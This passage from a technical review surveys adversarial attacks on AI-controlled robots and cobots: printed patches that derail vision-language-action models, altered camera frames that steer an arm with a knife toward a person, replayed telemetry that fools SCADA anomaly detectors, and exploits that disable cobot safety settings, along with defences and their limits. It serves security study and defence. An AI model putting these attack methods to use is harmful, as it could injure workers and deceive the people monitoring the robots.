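The real-arm trials did not include a harmless patch for comparison. Any new object on the table can disrupt a VLA, and a sheet of paper may also cover something useful. Several teams tested harmless patches in simulation, where the effect of these patches varied widely. The next table shows the percentage of failed attempts, averaged over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

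| Study and model | No patch | Harmless patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Zhang, OpenVLA | 23.2 | 49.5 | 100 |
| Yin and Zhang, π0 | 14.5 | 19.2 | 62.6 |
| Lu and colleagues, OpenVLA | 23.5 | 28.3 | 99.5 |
| *One Patch, Many Policies*, FastWAM | 4.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| *One Patch, Many Policies*, LaWAM | 1.0 | 7.8 | 63.3 |

A harmless patch raised the failure rate by 5 to 33 percentage points. The computed pattern always raised it far more, so the pattern very likely caused much of the drop in performance on the PiPER too, though how much is unknown.

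### Retraining the vision encoder

Yin and Zhang's defence changes the model before deployment. They start with two identical copies of a trained VLA, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays fixed and receives clean images from four-step sequences, while the student receives the same images with an adversarial patch added. Training adjusts the student until its internal calculations on the patched images resemble the teacher's on the clean ones.

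Only the student's vision encoder changes. The language model and the part that produces the actions remain as they were, which is meant to preserve what the robot could already do. The training minimises a weighted sum of four differences between the two copies:

L = 0.5 L_features + 1.0 L_attention + 0.3 L_geometry + 0.3 L_time

The first term compares the features of each image region. The attention term compares how the two copies distribute their attention over the image, and it counts most because restoring that distribution is the main aim. The geometry term compares how the features of different regions relate to one another, emphasizing the regions relevant to the instruction. The last term compares how attention moves from one step to the next, because a patch tends to keep attention fixed in one place.

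Yin and Zhang removed each term in turn and measured how often OpenVLA failed in simulation:

| Training | Failures without a patch (%) | Failures with a patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 23.3 | 25.9 |
| Without features | 31.6 | 44.4 |
| Without attention | 23.8 | 87.5 |
| Without geometry | 23.5 | 38.8 |
| Without time | 23.5 | 28.6 |

The attention term accounted for most of the effect. But with that term alone, the model failed in 54.4% of attempts with a patch and became worse at its ordinary tasks, so the other terms were also necessary. The evidence for the time term is weak, because removing it changed the result by only 2.7 points, little more than the uncertainty between repeated runs.

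With all four terms, the failure rate under attack fell from 100% to 25.9%, close to the original model's 23.2% with no patch. With the earlier defence, which trains the encoder to keep its overall features stable, the model still failed in 96.6% of attempts under the same type of attack. The new method also adds no computation while the robot is working, unlike defences that clean each image first. The failure rate on long tasks was still 51.4%, but the original model failed in 46.2% of those without any patch.

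In the simulations, Yin and Zhang recomputed the patch against the retrained model, with full access to its encoder. This matters because a defence that stops an old patch may fail against a new one. For the real arm, they describe the retrained model as working "under the same attack", which suggests that the printed patch was computed against the original model. If so, the 67.4% is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it.

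They also did not test the retrained model on the real arm without a patch, so it is unknown whether retraining made it perform worse there under ordinary conditions. They expect future attackers to try patterns that imitate objects named in the instruction, and they note that retraining might make the model worse at handling unfamiliar objects. The defence comes without a proof, and an attacker might find a pattern that the training did not cover.

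### The missing sensor network

The full title of *VLAGuard* places the robots "within Wireless Sensor Networks", and its abstract mentions "WSN-assisted smart environments", but no experiment included such a network. Yin and Zhang count the PiPER's two cameras as a "localized multi-node sensor network", but they report no wireless link, no other sensors in the room and no exchange of data between robots. They write in their discussion that the defence protects isolated robots, and leave cross-checks with overhead cameras or other robots to future work.

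In a cobot cell, such checks would help only if the extra sensor provided independent evidence. A depth sensor, for example, could check whether the gripper is approaching the intended part. VLAGuard's results don't show whether this would work.

### Attackers with less information

Yin and Zhang assume the attacker has full access to the model. Four other studies make different assumptions, and each relaxes at least one condition of the 2025 attacks or gives the attacker a new kind of control.

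**A model the attacker has never seen.** Lu and colleagues compute a patch on one public model and apply it to others without any information about them. This can work if different models represent images in similar ways. Suppose that a matrix A approximately converts the features of the known model into those of the unknown one. If a patch changes the first model's features by Δz, the change Δg in the second satisfies

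‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) ‖Δz‖ - ε

where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector, and ε bounds the error of the conversion. A large change in the known model then guarantees some change in the unknown one, provided that σ_min(A) is not close to zero and ε is small. The fit was only moderate, with a linear conversion explaining about 65% of the variation in the second model's features. The formula therefore explains why transfer is possible but does not guarantee that a given patch will transfer.

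In the simulations, patches transferred much better between closely related models. A patch computed on OpenVLA reduced the success rate of one OpenVLA-OFT model, which is built on OpenVLA, from 98.25% to 5.75%. On π0, which has a different design and different training data, success fell only from 92% to 86%.

A drop that small may have little to do with the computed pattern. In Yin and Zhang's simulations, a random patch raised π0's failure rate by 4.7 percentage points. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) later tested Lu and colleagues' method on π0-FAST, a variant of π0. The model failed in 14.5% of attempts without a patch, 20.8% with a harmless patch and 26.0% with the computed one. An attacker who knows that a cell uses a relative of OpenVLA has a much better chance than one who knows nothing about the model.

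Wang and colleagues' attacker observes at most the first 40 steps of a task, then places a patch that stays in the scene for the rest. The simulated tasks allow between 220 and 520 steps, so the attacker sees at most about a fifth of the steps allowed. The attacker uses the model's attention maps to decide where to place the patch. The patch shifts the model's attention and pushes the arm towards a path that bends sharply.

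With 30 observed steps, this patch caused failure in 81% of simulated attempts on average. The 2025 attacks reached 55 to 59% with the same number of steps, although they come close to 100% with images from the whole task. Computing the new patch took about 50 seconds on one powerful graphics processor. In a factory, where a robot repeats the same job, an attacker could watch one cycle and place the patch before a later one.

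Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's access as partial, but the attacker can query the model and use its internal information. They concede that the method does not cover a fully black-box model. A visitor watching the arm through a window has the images but not the model's attention maps.

Han and colleagues use an image generator to make a patch that stays close to a natural picture while steering the robot towards a chosen action, such as standing still or moving forward. They rate the result on six computed measures of image quality, and it comes closer to an unaltered scene than earlier patches do. These measures cannot establish whether a worker would notice the patch.

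The attack also works without the model's parameters if the attacker can submit images and instructions and read the resulting actions. In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 86% of attempts on average with this version of the attack, compared with 39.5% with a harmless natural-looking patch. On the long tasks, the failure rates were closer, at 80% and 67%.

The main version needs 204,800 queries per patch, which would take nearly six hours at ten queries a second. The attacker also has to feed altered images directly to the model, which is possible with rented access to the same commercial model but not by only holding pictures in front of the robot.

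*One Patch, Many Policies* describes a patch that the attacker can move beneath different objects to choose which one the robot will mishandle. The attack also targets world-action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as choosing actions. The attacker has white-box access to one such model, FastWAM, and needs no information about the others.

In simulation, the more effective of two versions of the patch reduced FastWAM's success rate from 95.5% to 32.5% and that of LaWAM, a model it was not designed for, from 99% to about 37%. FastWAM outputs 32 actions at a time, so a single misleading image can affect many steps. In a robot cell, the patch might be on a tray liner or a mat under a part. The paper points out that overall failure does not prove control over a particular object, because a patch that ruins every movement would also make the robot fail.

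### Printed, simulated and pasted patches

The word "physical" can be misleading in this literature. Both Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues use it as a heading for simulator results, where it refers to patches computed on a model trained on recordings of real robots. In Lu and colleagues' results, one OpenVLA-OFT model still succeeded in 40.25% of attempts under a "physical" patch, but that patch was not printed or placed in front of a camera.

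Other tests combine a real arm with a digital patch. In experiments with PASA-KV, another recent attack, software overlaid the patch on a real robot's images. The arm physically moves in such a test, so its mistakes change the next image. But the attacker needs access to the image data, and the patch is not degraded by printing, lighting or focus.

Four of the studies did place a printed patch in front of a real robot:

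| Study | Arm | Tasks completed without and with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Zhang | PiPER tabletop arm | 71.6% and 23.0%, with 500 trials each |
| Wang and colleagues | ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro | 72% and 12% on one task, 58% and 8% on another, with 50 trials each |
| Lu and colleagues | Not named | Three tasks, three attempts, all failed with the patch |
| Han and colleagues | Franka, with seven joints | One task shown, no success rate |

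Wang and colleagues provide the best independent support for the PiPER results. Over their two tasks, successes fell from 65 to 10 in 100 trials. Their patch was 18 centimetres square and stood on a rigid support facing an overhead camera, a position that favours the attacker. They did not report a comparison with a harmless sheet on the real arm either.

Lu and colleagues' test is the only one of the four in which the attacker had no access to the victim's model, but it is too small to estimate a success rate. They suggest that printed patches may work less well than simulated ones because real scenes are more cluttered and blurred, and because a real robot smooths its movements, which can partly compensate for a wrong command.

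In Han and colleagues' demonstration, a Franka arm had to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the printed patch entered the camera's view, resumed when somebody removed the patch, and stopped again when the patch returned. This is convincing evidence that the patch stopped the arm in that scene, but it does not show how often the attack would work in others.

Size limits all of these attacks. In Yin and Zhang's simulations, OpenVLA failed in 70 to 80% of attempts when the patch covered 2% of the picture, and in every attempt when it covered 5%. If a camera's view covers a workbench of 100 by 75 centimetres, a square patch covering 5% of it is about 19 centimetres wide. Such a sheet is easy to see, though people might not find it suspicious if it looked like a poster or a packing label.

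### A failed task and an injured person

The success rates in these studies measure whether the robot finished its job. A failed attempt counts the same whether the arm stood still, worked too slowly, dropped a cube or swung towards somebody's head. A robot could also brush against a person on the way to the basket and still be counted as successful.

The reports of the printed-patch tests mention no person within reach of the arm and give no contact force or distance from a forbidden area. The tests are therefore less direct evidence of danger than the card-picking trials, which counted how often the gripper struck a hand. ANNIE, a study of altered camera images, does measure safety separately. The pouring task on the PiPER comes closest to recording a hazard, because a major spill counted as failure. But Yin and Zhang do not say how many failures were spills, and the danger would depend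 on the liquid.

The danger also depends on the attacker's goal. A patch that makes the arm freeze mainly interrupts work, unless the arm is pressing on someone or holding something heavy over them.

The arm in Han and colleagues' demonstration stopped only because it was receiving commands not to move, and it had not entered a monitored stop. This suggests a less obvious hazard, in which a worker who thought the robot had broken down might reach into the cell, pick up the sheet of paper and set the arm moving again. No one seems to have tested this with a person, and a separate safety sensor should prevent it in a well-designed cell.

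Patches that change the arm's direction are more worrying. Wang and colleagues compared the movement that the model chose with and without their patch, at the first simulated step after the patch appeared. Most directions differed by 30 to 60 degrees. If two arms start from the same point and each travel a distance r, with an angle θ between their paths, they end up

2 r sin(θ/2)

apart. After 20 centimetres, a difference of 30 to 60 degrees would put the gripper about 10 to 20 centimetres from where it should be. In practice, the model chooses a new direction at every step, so the actual distance could be smaller or larger. Even so, a sudden turn of this size could surprise someone standing beside a cobot.

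The harm such a turn could do depends on the arm. Yin and Zhang call the PiPER a tabletop manipulator, and the Franka is a common research arm. The ROKAE is probably the closest of the named arms to an industrial cobot, but Wang and colleagues do not call it a cobot or describe its safety functions. A light arm moving a toy gives little indication of how hard a larger machine would hit a person.

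The patches also leave some protections intact. The attacker in Wang and colleagues' study cannot alter the robot's controller, so any limits on speed and force would still apply to the false commands. A laser scanner would also keep working. The risk is greater in a cell that relies on the same VLA for both the task and avoiding people, because one patch could disrupt both.

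## Attacks through the network: altered camera images and false robot data

A printed patch has a fixed pattern, loses some detail in printing, and works only while the camera has a good view of it. An intruder in the robot cell's network has none of these limits. They can change every pixel of every image, adapt each change to what the robot is doing, and stop at any moment. They can also falsify the data the robot reports, replace its program or alter its safety settings without touching the images.

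These attacks require an intruder to get into the network unnoticed, and passwords, encryption and monitoring can prevent that. A patch avoids these defenses because the camera captures it as part of a genuine image.

### Altering images on their way to the model

*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who changes a robot's camera images before they reach the model that controls it. The attacker could change them in the memory that stores them, on the link to a remote server, or in the camera itself if a supplier has hidden a malicious circuit there. Huang and colleagues consider the link the most serious weakness, because many robots lack the computing power to run a large model and send their images to a server, often over public Wi-Fi.

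The researchers cite earlier work for each route and did not intercept a live link. They attacked two models, ACT and Baku, which have between 10 and 100 million parameters and are small enough to run on a computer in the cell. The link to a server is therefore a greater concern for large VLAs than for these models.

The attack needs a new target for each frame. A goal such as bringing a knife close to a person does not determine how the picture should change at a given moment. A second neural network, trained for the particular task, therefore takes the current images and outputs a small shift in the robot's movement:

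ã_t = a_t + Δa_t

Here a_t is the movement the model would normally choose at step t, Δa_t is the shift, and ã_t is the movement the attacker wants. Software then makes faint changes to the image until the model's output is close to ã_t. The calculation starts again with the next images, so the target can follow the robot and the person.

A printed patch has to work across many images, whereas a change made to a camera image over the network has to work only for that image. The attacker has to finish calculating the change before the robot needs the image, because a real robot would not pause for the result as a simulation can. The attacker may not have to alter every image. In one simulated scenario, altering about one frame in three was enough for the attack to succeed every time.

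### Three levels of violation

Huang and colleagues counted safety violations instead of failed tasks. They used ISO/TS 15066 to define three levels of violation (critical, dangerous and risky) and tested nine simulated tabletop tasks, three for each level, with 20 runs per task. ACT or Baku controlled a Franka arm, and the attacker had full access to the model. The percentages below are averages of the published per-task results.

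| Level | What counts as a violation | Tasks | Baku (%) | ACT (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A dangerous tool comes too close to a person | Cutting an apple, opening a can, opening a box with scissors | 83 | 60 | 72 |
| Dangerous | The arm or an object moves too fast near a person, or the gripper lets go too early | Placing a cup, a fork and an apple | 60 | 43 | 52 |
| Risky | The robot hits something it should not touch, with nobody close by | Putting a sponge in a sink, pouring wine, taking coffee | 53 | 47 | 50 |

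The paper's introduction gives the same 50% average for risky tasks but different averages for the other two levels, 52% for critical tasks and 67% for dangerous ones. These two averages do not match the results for the individual tasks. According to the introduction, the attack worked best in tasks where speed was the hazard, but according to the task results, it worked best when the robot held a sharp tool.

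The averages also hide a wide spread. Opening a box with scissors led to a violation in every run with both models, but placing a cup did so in only 10% of runs with Baku and 20% with ACT. (All 18 published rates are multiples of 10%, although 20 runs allow steps of 5%, so they may be rounded.)

The three levels follow ISO/TS 15066 only loosely. Huang and colleagues derive the critical level from the monitored stop, which halts the robot when a person enters the workspace, but their rule only requires a minimum distance. The risky level concerns damage to equipment, which is not the specification's main subject. None of the levels measures the force of a contact, but the classification still distinguishes danger from failure.

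An attack's effect on task success can differ widely from its effect on safety. When ACT placed the cup, the attack made every run fail but caused a safety violation in only 20%. When Baku put an apple on a plate, the attack reduced task success by only a fifth but caused a violation in 70% of runs, so checking only whether the apple had arrived would have missed most of the danger.

Huang and colleagues do not report how often the robots broke the same rules without an attack, but one of their comparisons provides a partial baseline. Shifting the movement in random directions caused violations in 10% of runs, compared with 30% for always shifting it in a fixed direction towards the person and 50% for the trained network's shifts.

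In the black-box test, where the attacker had no access to ACT and computed the image changes on a substitute model, the attack succeeded in 10% of runs, compared with 50% with full access. Random shifts had also achieved 10%, although Huang and colleagues take the black-box result as support for their method. If this test also consisted of 20 runs, 10% is only two successes.

### A knife and a recorded attack

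In a physical test, Huang and colleagues gave a UR3 a knife and instructed it to cut an apple. The UR3 is a small cobot from the manufacturer of the card picker's arm. In 4 of 10 trials, it turned the knife towards a nearby person and approached them. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for this rate runs from about 12% to 74%.

In these trials, the researchers applied the attack to recorded sequences rather than live images, and the robot then played back the resulting movements. In a closed loop, each movement would have changed the next picture. The model might then have recovered, or the attacker might have used the new picture to correct the approach, so the real success rate could be lower or higher.

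A laser scanner might also have stopped the arm. Force limits would help less, because a knife can cut with a force that would be harmless if applied by a padded arm.

### Steering a robot by switching patches

In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker continuous control over a robot's path. The attacker overlays patches on the camera's video stream and switches between them to push the robot in different directions. Four researchers played the attacker and steered the robot to goals they chose, with a 100% success rate in every setting. The robot almost never reached these goals by itself.

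The individual patches were less reliable than this. In a simulated navigation task, a patch pushed the robot in the intended direction in only 66 to 70% of cases. On a real wheeled robot, the rate was 75 to 97%, depending on how the model generated movements. Unlike with the printed card patch, an attacker who watches the robot can correct a wrong turn with the next patch, so even unreliable patches give enough control to steer it.

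The attacker needs full access to the model and must alter every image throughout the attack. Each patch covers a quarter of the picture but changes the pixels by at most a quarter of their range, so the scene remains partly visible underneath. A printed sheet would hide what is behind it and might not have the same effect. The only physical robot in the study was an iRobot Create 3, a wheeled robot with no arm, so it is unknown whether the method could guide a cobot's gripper.

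### A false picture of the robot

Altered camera images change what the robot does, but its own sensors still report where the arm went. In *CORMAND2*, Pu, He and colleagues (2024) describe software that makes an industrial robot run an altered program and replaces this movement data with recordings of normal work. The SCADA monitoring system then shows the robot working normally. Pu and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, malware that changed the speed of centrifuges while replaying normal speeds to the monitoring system.

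Researchers built a small assembly line in which two ABB IRB120 arms take parts from a conveyor, join them into a cylinder and store it. They also tested five robots from KUKA, Universal Robots, COMAU, NACHI and UFACTORY, and collected more than three million data packets in total. The ABB robots sent their movement data and user names in readable form and protected passwords only weakly. The packets contained checks for transmission errors, but the rules for computing these checks are public, so an intruder who alters a packet can recompute its checks.

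The software first records the robot's movements until it has identified a complete work cycle. It then repeatedly replays that cycle to the SCADA system while the robot carries out the altered program. Replaying an incomplete cycle would produce a visible jump on the screen.

Pu and colleagues tested the deception on an anomaly detector from earlier research, which looks for unusual joint angles and speeds. It flagged 2.4% of the readings during 100 manipulated cycles and 2.7% during 100 normal ones. The detector received normal data both times, so it could not tell them apart. On the other robots, it flagged an average of 0.40% during manipulated cycles and 0.45% during normal ones.

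The attack also left little trace in the network traffic. Altering a packet delayed it by 1.7 milliseconds on average, and the number of packets on the ABB line rose by only 0.42 to 1.10%.

Pu and colleagues changed the robots' speed and acceleration in steps of 10% to measure the effect on production. Lower settings reduced output, but not in proportion, because the robots also spend time waiting for a camera to locate the parts. For example, if a 20-second cycle consists of 15 seconds of movement and 5 seconds of waiting, it takes 35 seconds at half speed, so output falls by 43% rather than 50%. The researchers present their measurements as a graph and do not give a single figure for the loss.

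They also demonstrated two kinds of sabotage. In one, a robot blocked the camera's view with a part, which prevented the arms from picking up more parts. In the other, a robot put its part in the wrong position and produced a defective assembly. They mention danger to people, but support this with reports of earlier factory accidents rather than a test.

The deception would probably work less well in a cobot cell. Pu and colleagues assume that the robots do repetitive work and that operators have little access to them while they run. The card picker follows a different path for every visitor, so a recorded cycle would soon look wrong. A worker beside the arm can also see what it is really doing. But that worker might notice an odd movement too late to avoid it, and investigators would later find a record of normal operation.

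### Changing the safety settings

The most serious network attack on a cobot removes its protections. In 2017, the security firm IOActive combined six flaws in the software of Universal Robots' UR3, UR5 and UR10 to do this from elsewhere on the network. The attack, described in *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots*, changes the safety limits, disables the virtual boundaries around the robot's workspace, switches off emergency buttons and sensors, and then swings the arm around.

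IOActive ran the demonstration in the manufacturer's simulator, using control software taken from a real robot, and reports no test near a person. To show how an arm without limits could injure someone, it cites a Canadian study that found even the UR5 strong enough to fracture a skull at low speed.

Changing these settings also invalidates the risk assessment. The manufacturer's user guide, quoted by IOActive (2017), requires staff to treat the whole system as new and repeat the approval process if any safety parameter changes. After a secret change, staff would keep relying on an assessment that no longer applies to their robot.

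IOActive reported the flaws in January 2017, but Universal Robots had not fixed them when the details appeared in August. Rethink Robotics, another cobot manufacturer in the same research, fixed its own flaws in February, according to SecurityWeek.

In July 2018, a US government advisory described two critical flaws in Universal Robots' controllers. According to TechTarget's *How do newly found flaws affect robot controllers?*, one let an attacker use built-in credentials to reset passwords, and the other let an attacker send commands to the arm without logging in. AusCERT's *Universal Robots announce critical vulnerabilities in their controllers* (2018) lists the solution as "mitigation", which usually means limiting the risk without removing the flaw. In *Week of Universal Robots bugs exposing insecurity*, the robot-security company Alias Robotics, which had reported many more flaws in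 2019, accuses Universal Robots of knowingly ignoring the problem. This is one side's account, and Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in robot security.

### The flaw of May 2026

Universal Robots handled a recent case differently, publishing an advisory together with a fix. *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw in the Dashboard Server, a network service in the PolyScope 5 software that runs the company's cobots. An attacker who can reach the service can run commands on the robot's operating system without a password. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on a common severity scale. Version 5.25.1 fixes it, and customers who cannot update can turn the service off or restrict which computers may connect.

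The attack works only if the service is on and the attacker can reach it. Universal Robots says its robots are not meant to be directly accessible from the internet and that a company firewall normally prevents such access. *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also recommends keeping control systems off exposed networks. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw when the advisories appeared.

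A firewall at the edge of a company's network does not stop an intruder who is already inside. Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty, who found the flaw, says in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that factory networks often have no internal barriers, so gaining a foothold may not be hard. She describes control of a single cobot, which could endanger people, as the least severe outcome. The intruder might then take over a whole fleet and the equipment connected to it.

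In *Cobots vs. Hackers* (Dodds, 2026), Martin Olesen, head of software product management at Universal Robots, argues that fears of hackers making cobots hit workers are unwarranted today. He says independent safety-rated functions should maintain protective stops and limits on speed and force even if an attacker takes over the main controller.

Whether he is right depends on who can change the settings that these functions enforce. In IOActive's demonstration, the attacker could set a new speed limit and so did not have to defeat the existing one. Separate safety hardware offers little protection if it accepts new limits from a compromised computer. The reports on the 2026 flaw do not mention a test of whether an attacker could change the safety settings that way.

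The card trials showed that harm is possible even with correct settings. An intruder who can command the arm directly could aim the gripper at the hand of anyone who came within reach.

### What encryption, authentication and monitoring can stop

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. Message authentication adds a code, computed from the message and a secret key, that lets the receiver detect changes. Network monitoring looks for unusual connections or traffic. The table compares how these three defenses affect the attacks.

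| Attack | Encryption | Message authentication | Network monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering images or robot data on the network | Hides the content | Reveals changes, and replays if each message has a protected counter | May detect the interception |
| Altering images inside the camera or memory | No effect | No effect if the code is added after the change | No effect |
| Exploiting a flaw in the robot's controller | Little effect if the attacker can connect | Rejects forged commands, unless the flaw bypasses the check | May detect unusual connections |
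| Placing a printed patch in the scene | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Authentication with a secret key would protect best against the attacks on images and movement data. Pu and colleagues recommend digests, short codes computed from a message, and name the standard methods MD5 and SHA256. Without a key, an intruder who alters the message can compute a new digest, as the researchers' own attack software does with the existing checks. The code also has to cover a counter or the time, because otherwise a recording of a genuine message would still pass, and their attack consists largely of such recordings.

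Pu and colleagues doubt that industrial robots can support strong encryption and digests, because the ABB controller has only 1 GB of memory and a processor slower than 1 GHz. Their own traffic figures make this objection look weak. A moving robot and the SCADA exchange about 16,000 packets a minute, and the paper's example message contains 169 bytes. Even if every packet were that long, the processor would have to encrypt only about 45 kilobytes a second, which it should be able to do. The other obstacles they mention are more convincing: manufacturers pay too little attention to security, and updates require the factory to stop production.

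Encryption also leaves the timing of messages visible. Dodds reports that University of Waterloo researchers identified the actions of a Kinova Gen3 arm from its encrypted traffic with 97% accuracy. An intruder could use this to time an attack. Olesen objects that the researchers knew the short list of possible movements in advance and had an identical robot for training, which an intruder in a real factory would not have. He considers it more effective to divide the network into separate zones, so that a compromised office computer cannot reach a robot.

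CORMAND2 barely changed the volume of traffic, so monitoring cannot rely on volume alone. Pu and colleagues propose measuring the robot's power use with a device that is not connected to the factory network. If the reported movements do not match the power the arm consumes, the reports are probably false. Their prototype detected the attack in 96.5% of cases, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, but they concede that it can raise false alarms.

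Power monitoring would not detect altered camera images or a printed patch, because the robot makes the movements it reports and its power use matches them. With a patch in the card cell, the camera would send a genuine picture with a valid authentication code, and the server would receive the detector's coordinates unchanged. The SCADA would correctly report that the gripper had closed, but nothing in the data would show that it had closed on somebody's fingers.

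Network security can still make a patch harder to design. Strict access controls on the client and the server would have forced the attacker in the card experiment to use black-box methods, which are much less reliable, unless the detector's file was already public or copied.

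## Defences for the detector, and what can be proved about them

Encryption and access controls do not stop a printed patch, so a defence has to work on the image itself or check it against another sensor. Researchers have tried removing the patch before the detector runs, training the detector to withstand it, and designing detectors with provable limits on what a patch can do. Nearly all their tests used everyday photographs, pedestrian images and street scenes. One exception is the fine-tuning of vision-language-action models, which Yin and Zhang tested on a tabletop arm.

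### Finding the patch and blacking it out

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, look for two signs of a patch. One is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. Their software compares each small area of the picture with its neighbours by computing the mutual information

I(A; B) = H(A) - H(A|B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the pixels in area A, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains once area B is known. H(A|B) is much lower than H(A) when A and B are neighbouring areas of a wall or a sleeve, but only slightly lower when the edge of a patch separates them.

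The other sign is a difference in image quality. PAD compresses the picture again at several levels and measures how much each area changes, since an area from another source tends to change by a different amount. It then combines the two measurements, compares them with outlines from a general segmentation model and blacks out the areas that match. It needs no examples of patches. The quality test should work best on patches pasted in digitally, because a camera records a printed patch and its background together.

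*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested PAD and ten other defences on 11 detectors and 94 types of patch. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7%. PAD raised it to 76.1%, but took about 30 seconds per image. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 48 metres in that time.

They also printed 30 patches and photographed them from 3 to 9 metres away. PAD did worse than many of the other defences on these photographs because it often mistook people for patches and blacked out the person as well as the pattern. In a robot cell, this would have the same effect as a successful attack. All the defences worked worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where average precision was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

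### Training against patches

In adversarial training, the attack becomes part of the detector's training. With θ for the detector's parameters and A(p, x, l, t) for image x with patch p pasted in, the aim is

min over θ of E[ max over p of L(f_θ(A(p, x, l, t)), y) ]

Here y is the correct answer and L is the error. Training alternates between an inner step, which searches for the most harmful patch, and an outer step, which adjusts the detector to reduce the harm. Ad-YOLO, one of the defences in the comparison, does this and also trains the detector to report "patch" as a separate class.

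The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the training examples. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their larger collection and tested them on two kinds of patch missing from it. Against one kind, retraining raised average precision from 4.2% to 71.3% with SAC, a defence that learns to outline patches, but only from 18.3% to 22.4% with Ad-YOLO. More varied examples can therefore help a great deal against unfamiliar patches, but a factory can't rely on them to do so.

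Training a detector against attacks can also make it worse at its normal work. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) cites an earlier detector that lost about 26% of its average precision on ordinary photographs after training against faint changes to the whole picture. The loss from training against patches may be different.

*Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adds a computed border around each picture and leaves the detector unchanged. The method optimises the border and an adversarial patch against each other until the border largely cancels the patch's effect. The border is the same for every picture, so an attacker who obtained a copy could compute a new patch with the border in place.

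### An attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. For example, if a defence looks for abrupt changes between pixels, the attacker can penalise such changes when computing the patch, which makes it smoother. Zheng and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on the nine defences in their comparison that have no proof. They present these results as a graph, so the last column gives only their assessment. The other figures are average precision for detecting people under ordinary attacks.

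| Defence | How it works | Mean (%) | Lowest (%) | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Uses a generative model to find areas unlike clean images | 76.5 | 55.8 | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | Finds areas unrelated to their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Uses a network trained to detect patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | Affected |
| LGS | Smooths areas with abrupt pixel changes | 71.6 | 29.6 | Bypassed by smoother patches |
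| Ad-YOLO | Trains the detector to report patches | 63.1 | 26.6 | Affected |
| SAC | Uses a network trained to outline patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Finds areas unusually dense in information | 58.9 | 19.0 | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Finds unusually strong internal signals | 56.7 | 6.4 | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | Uses a generative model with random steps | 56.2 | 12.0 | Less affected than NutNet |

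No defence in the table is strong, fast and resistant to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. NutNet has the best average but is more vulnerable to these attacks than DIFFender, and PAD resists them but is far too slow for a robot. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the difficulty of computing gradients through its large segmentation model, and DIFFender's to its randomness. Both hinder one kind of attack, and a better attack might get around them.

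Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, are also hard to remove. With one such patch type, average precision was 73.48% without a defence and 73.47% with SAC. But these patches are weaker attacks. With a classic patch of the kind Thys and colleagues designed, average precision without a defence was only 33.9%.

### How DetectorGuard worked

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can cause a stated error. The proof covers adaptive attacks because it makes no assumption about how the attacker designs the pattern. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the correct answer, from certified detection, which guarantees a warning whenever a patch changes the answer.

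DetectorGuard was the first certified defence for object detectors against patches that hide objects. It ran an ordinary detector, searched the image for objects by a separate method, and compared the results. The separate search relied on a network called BagNet, whose internal features each depend on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. ResNet-50, a common network of similar design, has features that can depend on a square 483 pixels wide. That is wider than a 416-pixel image, so a small patch can influence almost every feature in ResNet-50.

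In each direction, the number of BagNet features that a patch can reach is at most

⌈(p + r - 1) / s⌉

where p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the square that each feature depends on, s is the spacing between squares, and the brackets mean rounding up. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, the result is 8. A patch can therefore affect 64 features out of 2,304, or less than 3%.

A window of 8 by 8 features then moved across the picture. At each position, a classifier replaced negative values with zero and added up the evidence for every class of object and for "background". To hide an object, a patch could therefore at most reduce the evidence within its reach to zero, and it could not cancel evidence from elsewhere. The program combined the results of overlapping windows and marked every location where the evidence for some object exceeded a threshold.

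The program compared these marks with the detector's boxes and raised an alarm if a dense cluster of marks lay outside every box. This should happen when a patch deletes a person's box but cannot erase the marks. If a box contained no marks, the program accepted the box and raised no alarm, because the window classifier often missed real objects. Because of this rule, average precision on one set of ordinary photographs fell only from 92.9% to 92.4%.

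### What DetectorGuard guaranteed

Xiang and Mittal tested whether they could certify an object using a photograph in which the detector had found it. For every possible position of the patch, they set the evidence that the patch could affect to zero and checked whether enough marks remained on the object to form a cluster. If enough remained at every position, any patch of that size, whatever its pattern, would either leave a box over part of the object or set off the alarm.

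The tests used a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which covers 0.6% of a 416 by 416 image. The table shows the share of all objects certified with YOLOv4 as the ordinary detector, and how often the alarm went off in images without a patch.

| Pictures | Patch far from object (%) | Patch near it (%) | Patch on it (%) | Pictures with a false alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, everyday photographs | 24.6 | 18.6 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
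| MS COCO, everyday photographs | 10.1 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| KITTI, street scenes from a car | 30.6 | 10.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

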